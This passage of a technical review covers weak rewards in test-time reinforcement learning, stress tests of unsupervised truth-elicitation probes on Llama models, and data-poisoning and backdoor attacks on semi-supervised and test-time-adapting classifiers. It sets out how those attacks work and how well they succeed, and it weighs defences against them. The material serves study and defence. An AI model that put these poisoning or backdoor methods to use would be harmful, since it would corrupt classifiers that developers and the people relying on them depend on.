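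Even without such a pattern, votes were a poorer reward than correct answers over a whole training run. After 20 steps, training with votes had raised the majority accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct answers had raised it to 84.5%. The vote errors also added up slightly faster over successive steps than unrelated errors would. These runs were far shorter than the 1,000 steps after which He and colleagues saw even their most stable setting collapse, so the two results do not conflict.

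Collecting more votes per question doesn't solve the problem. If a question has two possible answers and each response is right with probability 60%, the majority of 101 responses is right about 98% of the time, but if that probability is 40%, the majority is right only 2% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a wrong but decisive majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Their method, published in November 2026, makes more cautious updates on questions where the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it can't detect when a decisive majority is wrong.

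The pattern extends beyond maths. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four confidence-based rewards on programming problems and found that they improved performance at first but later risked reinforcing wrong solutions.

Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve, and on these tasks a model can get a more informative reward. In one experiment, He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target and then check their own expressions. Accuracy rose more than with an entropy reward, without the usual collapse. Programs and formal proofs can be checked even better, because a computer can run the program or verify the proof.

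### The 2026 stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks are too easy for these methods. In those benchmarks, truth is the most prominent feature, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties.

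They compared several ways of getting true-or-false judgements from Llama 3.1 models. Some were probes, including contrast-consistent search, a method that uses the direction in which the "yes" and "no" activations differ most (PCA), and a probe trained on labelled easy claims about which of two numbers is larger. In *bootstrapped prompting*, the model labels some examples, then labels them again with the first labels included in its prompt. This gives labels about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximisation, with much less computation.

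| Challenge | Test | Model size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent feature | Choose the correct maths solution when "a professor" backs one at random | 8B | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| Prominent feature | Judge whether political statements are factually correct | 8B | Nearly all methods tracked political leaning more closely than correctness |
| Unbalanced training set | Rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on 99% or 100% safe examples | 8B and 70B | All but one method scored 75% or less, where guessing gives 50% |
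| No definite answer | Be confident about maths and unsure about political values | 70B | Every method was about as confident on both |

Accuracy fell more when the added feature was more prominent. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense changed it by less than 2. Even when the prompt clearly asked whether comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

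Unbalanced data cause trouble for probes because of step 3 of contrast-consistent search. Suppose an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If 99% of the training claims are correct, the average is 0.98 for "yes" statements and −0.98 for "no" statements. Subtracting these averages leaves only 0.02 and −0.02 for a correct claim, so almost any other feature is more prominent. If all the claims are correct, subtracting the averages leaves 0 for every statement.

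As this predicts, the contrast-consistent and PCA probes did much worse at checking maths after training only on correct solutions. Training only on incorrect solutions should have been just as harmful, but it did not lower their performance, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. On the computer commands, even balanced training gave poor results. In a post about the study, Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to prominent features such as length.

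A method does well on the last test if it gives political value judgements scores near the middle and spreads out its scores for correct and incorrect maths. The measure is the share of the total variance that comes from the maths scores. If maths scores are 2 and −2 and political scores are 1 and −1, in equal numbers, the share is 80%. If both sets of scores are equally spread out, it is 50%. No method reached 60%, although some ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

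Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, in the hope that some would track truth, as with the disagreeing heads described earlier. They also tried adding labelled easy questions, either when training a probe or when choosing among probes. Both remedies helped in some cases, but no technique was reliable on any of the three challenges. Combined PCA probes avoided the political-leaning error but not the toxicity error. The single exception in the table's third row was the probe trained only on easy number comparisons, which scored 87% with the 70B model but only 67% with the 8B model.

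Canavan and colleagues gave the methods some help that a developer would not have, such as using test labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true". But they did not test fine-tuning or the confidence term from weak-to-strong training, which might do better. They also acknowledge that some of the datasets are unrealistic, especially the mixture of maths and politics.

### Do pretrained models already represent the right answer?

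Wen and colleagues argue that pretrained models have already learned concepts such as correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, so developers shouldn't need to teach them again. Some of their results support this. On misconceptions, larger models brought their method closer to the results of training on correct labels. The method's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors, perhaps because the method's labels matched a concept the model already had.

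*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical defence. A large model can fit a few labels in many ways, so training requires a criterion for choosing among them. The paper proposes choosing the most coherent set of answers, meaning the set to which the pretrained model gives the highest joint probability. It argues that this is the best practical criterion because the pretrained model has learned from the largest available sample of data.

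But the most coherent answers are not necessarily the true ones. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a model trained to imitate human text may learn common misconceptions. Answers that follow a misconception or defer to a professor can also be coherent. The stress tests suggest that an unsupervised objective may fail to find the truth even when the model represents it, since training on a few easy labels produced a much better probe for the computer commands in the same 70B model.

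Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles a model should follow and checking that it interprets them as intended. Canavan and colleagues warn that developers could not realistically test a method on a task such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, so the method's failure might stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe.

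## Can someone who supplies the unlabelled data control the classifier?

Some target inputs come from a neutral source such as a new scanner, but others come from people who may want the classifier to fail. Developers often collect unlabelled images from the open web, and a classifier that adapts after deployment trains on whatever its users submit. Reviewing every input by hand would prevent many attacks, but it would also require most of the labour that using unlabelled data saves.

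Supplying harmful training data on purpose is called *data poisoning*. An attacker who can add unlabelled inputs but cannot set any labels may try to make the classifier give a particular input a chosen wrong label. The attacker may instead try to plant a *backdoor*, which makes the classifier give that label to any input with a certain mark, called a trigger, or try to increase errors for everyone. How well an attack works depends on the share of the data the attacker controls and on what the attacker knows about the model.

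### Leading a label from one image to another

Consistency methods such as FixMatch spread labels from labelled examples to similar unlabelled ones. The expansion theorem described earlier assumes that inputs from different classes are rarely neighbours, but an attacker can supply inputs that connect two classes.

In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) added a series of unlabelled images that changed gradually from a labelled image of one class to a test image of another. The network learned the label of the first image, then gave the same label to each image in turn, including the test image.

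In the main tests, the attacker knew the training method and at least one labelled image. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled images, or about 50 in a set of 50,000, made the classifier give the test image the attacker's chosen wrong label in 67% of attempts. This is an average over three training methods and three image collections, with eight attempts for each combination tested. Poisoning 0.5% raised the success rate to 91%. When the attacker knew none of the labelled images and poisoned 1% of the data, the classifier gave the test image the chosen label in about half of the attempts and some wrong label in all of them.

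The poisoned networks were as accurate as usual on other images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack. More accurate training methods were easier to attack. The attack succeeded over 80% of the time against the three newest methods but rarely against four older ones, which reached only about 60% accuracy. Carlini suggests that the better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, which would include the poison. Raising the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 cut the attack's success rate against one method, MixMatch, from 5 in 8 to 1 in 8, but the attack still succeeded 7 times in 8 against FixMatch.

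These experiments had little or no shift between the labelled and unlabelled data. A large shift would probably help the attacker, because fewer labelled examples would lie close enough to the poisoned inputs to contradict a false label.

### Aligning the wrong classes

Zhao and colleagues' example showed that alignment can match every target input with a source input of the opposite class. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, deliberately caused this kind of mismatch. Their attacker added poisoned examples to the labelled source data and chose their labels, which someone who supplies only unlabelled data cannot do.

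Researchers took digit images equal to 10% of the target set, labelled each one as the next digit up, and added them to the source set. Fitting these labels moved the added images of each digit towards the wrong source class, and alignment moved the remaining target images with them. In one transfer between two collections of handwritten digits, the accuracy of domain-adversarial training fell from 92% to 1%. Adding mislabelled source images instead did not lower accuracy.

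On Office-31, where the network started from pretrained features, accuracy fell from 84% to 60% for adaptation from Amazon pictures to pictures from one of the cameras, and from 65% to 18% in the other direction.

Mehra and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the target error:

$$R_T \ge m - R_S - d_1,$$

where $m$ is how much the source and target labelling rules differ when measured on the features, and $d_1$ is a distance between the two feature distributions. If $m$ is 90%, the source error is 2% and the distance is 0.05, the target error is at least 83%. Training reduces the last two terms, so it raises this limit unless it also reduces $m$.

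An attacker without access to labels could exploit the errors that alignment causes when label frequencies differ between source and target. Suppose half the source scans and half of 1,000 honest target scans show tumours, and the attacker adds 1,000 normal scans to the target. A perfectly aligned classifier with no source error then wrongly flags at least 500 normal scans as tumours. If the attacker's scans look like the honest normal ones, about 167 of these errors are on honest scans. Mehra and colleagues did not test this attack. Reweighting the source by estimated label frequency should prevent much of the harm, because the added scans really are normal.

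### Inputs that share a batch

Tent and many other test-time methods normalise internal signals using each batch's mean and standard deviation, so one user's input can change the prediction for another user's input. Suppose 19 legitimate scans produce an internal signal with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A scan with a signal of 2.5 is normalised to +0.5. If an attacker adds one input with a signal of 22, the mean rises to 3 and the standard deviation to about 4.5, so the same scan is normalised to about −0.1.

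*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested an attacker who knew the model's current parameters and could see every other input in the batch, as a malicious insider might. By controlling 10 of the 200 inputs in a batch, the attacker could make the model give another user's unaltered image a chosen wrong label more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, controlling 5% of the batch worked only about a quarter of the time, but controlling 20% worked at least 83% of the time. When the attacker aimed to raise the overall error rate instead, controlling 10% of each ImageNet-C batch increased Tent's error rate on the unaltered images from 45% to 75%.

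Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that these assumptions exaggerate the risk, because users of a cloud service normally can't see each other's inputs or the model's current parameters. The attacker in their experiments knows only the original model and the service's answers to the attacker's own inputs. The table gives error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C images when the attacker aims for general damage. Without adaptation, the error rate was 43.8%.

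| Method | Main safeguards | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack under these limits | Su and colleagues' stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | None | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | Skips uncertain predictions | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | Slow averaging, altered copies, partial resets | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | Repeated blending with the original model | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

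The older attack became much weaker under these limits, but the new one made Tent perform far worse than no adaptation. The attacker supplied half of all inputs, which is a large share for a busy service. Even so, the performance of CoTTA and ROID hardly changed, which suggests that the choice of adaptation method matters a lot.

Newer attacks are harder to notice. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, planted a backdoor during adaptation, again knowing only the original model. Across three sets of corrupted images and five adaptation methods, 67% to 97% of inputs with the trigger got the attacker's label, compared with at most 4% without the attack. The mix of predicted classes stayed close to normal, so a developer watching for one class to become too common would probably miss the attack.

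Other papers assume the attacker has different kinds of access. *R.I.P* (2024) describes a black-box attack, which doesn't require access to the model's parameters. The attack shifts the decision boundary of a chosen class over hundreds of adaptation steps. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies poisoning in federated systems, where many devices each adapt a shared model to their own users.

### Defences and honest shifts

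A legitimate change in the data can look like an attack. If a hospital opens a children's clinic, its classifier may receive a group of similar scans that differ from all earlier ones and mostly belong to one class. A defence that limits the influence of unusual inputs will also limit how much the classifier learns from the children's scans.

**Filtering by influence.** In Carlini's attack, each poisoned image gets its label mainly from a few other poisoned images, whereas many images influence the label of an ordinary one. Carlini's filter records how the prediction for each image changes after each pass through the data, then flags images whose changes closely follow those of a few others one pass earlier. This separated poisoned from ordinary images perfectly in every task tested. When an attack had failed, the filter still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the ordinary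 ones. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat the filter.

The filter doubles training time, because the developer has to retrain after removing the poison. The ordinary images it came closest to rejecting were near-duplicates, which that dataset could do without. But in a hospital, a few nearly identical scans might be the only examples of a rare tumour, and the filter could remove them. It could also remove useful data in stage-by-stage self-training, which spreads labels along a chain of intermediate inputs, if each stage contained only a few inputs.

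An attacker can also plant backdoors through unlabelled images, which Carlini did not study. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) proposes an addition to semi-supervised methods that counters such backdoors. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes an attack on training without any labels, in which an attacker with full knowledge of the model adds a trigger to a small share of the images.

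To limit an attacker's influence, Wu and colleagues blended each batch's means and variances with those from the source data. Giving the source values a weight of up to 60% barely reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C, but higher weights reduced it more. With a network that was also trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs, the 60% weight lowered the attack's success rate to about 20% when the attacker controlled 10% of the batch. But if a new scanner moves a signal's mean from 0 to 5, the blended mean at that weight moves only to 2. Using only the source values would stop attacks through these statistics, but most of Tent's improvement on CIFAR-10-C came from recalculating them.

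*MedBN* (2024) uses the median, which a few extreme inputs can barely move. In the example with 19 honest scans, the median would stay close to 2 despite one malicious input. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against this defence. The median also changes little in response to an honest minority, such as the first scans from a new machine.

A service can also adapt to each input separately, so that no user's input affects another's prediction. Wu and colleagues note that this avoids the risk but is usually less accurate than adapting to a whole batch.

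**Limits on updates.** Su and colleagues added safeguards one at a time to plain entropy minimisation and measured the error rate under two attacks.

| Safeguards | Attack with confident inputs | Attack with uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 74% |
| Skip uncertain predictions | 46% | 36% |
| Also train for agreement with altered copies | 24% | 20% |
| Also average the parameters slowly | 20% | 20% |

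These safeguards need not reduce accuracy when there is no attack, since CoTTA and ROID had lower error rates than Tent in that case too. But the test used artificial corruptions, and a new population may be harder to adapt to. The model may be uncertain about inputs from that population and skip them. Slow averaging also delays adaptation. In Su and colleagues' setting, each update gave the averaged model's previous parameters a weight of 99.9%, so halving the original parameters' weight would take about 690 updates, or nearly 140,000 inputs in batches of 200.

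Nguyen and Nguyen's malicious inputs passed the uncertainty filter because the model was more confident about them than about benign inputs. Slow averaging cut the attack's success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack raised it to 41%.

**Trusted checkpoints.** The periodic resets described earlier can also undo an attack, provided the saved model has never adapted to untrusted data. Su and colleagues tested a partial version that reset a random 1% or so of the parameters at a time. Used alone, it lowered the two error rates from 54% and 74% to 30% and 51%, but it did not help further when combined with the other safeguards. A full reset discards everything the model has learned from legitimate inputs, and it can't stop an attack that works through the statistics of a single batch, because the harm occurs before the next reset.

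**A labelled audit set**, a sample of target inputs labelled by humans, is the only one of these defences that can show whether a change in predictions is correct. A set of 200 labels would easily reveal a rise in error from 20% to 74%. It would probably miss a backdoor, because a trigger that appears on one input in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample.

The attacker's own inputs can also distort the audit. Suppose half of the inputs come from the attacker, and the classifier labels all of these correctly but mislabels 40% of the inputs from honest users. A random sample of all inputs would then show an error rate of about 20%. Sampling only from trusted users avoids this, but it may leave out the new population the classifier needs to learn about.

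Some of the labelling effort can go to inputs that a filter has flagged. If the filter removes 50 similar scans, a pathologist can examine them and return any genuine ones to the training set with correct labels. Scans of a rare tumour then stay in the data, and their labels no longer depend on the classifier's guesses.
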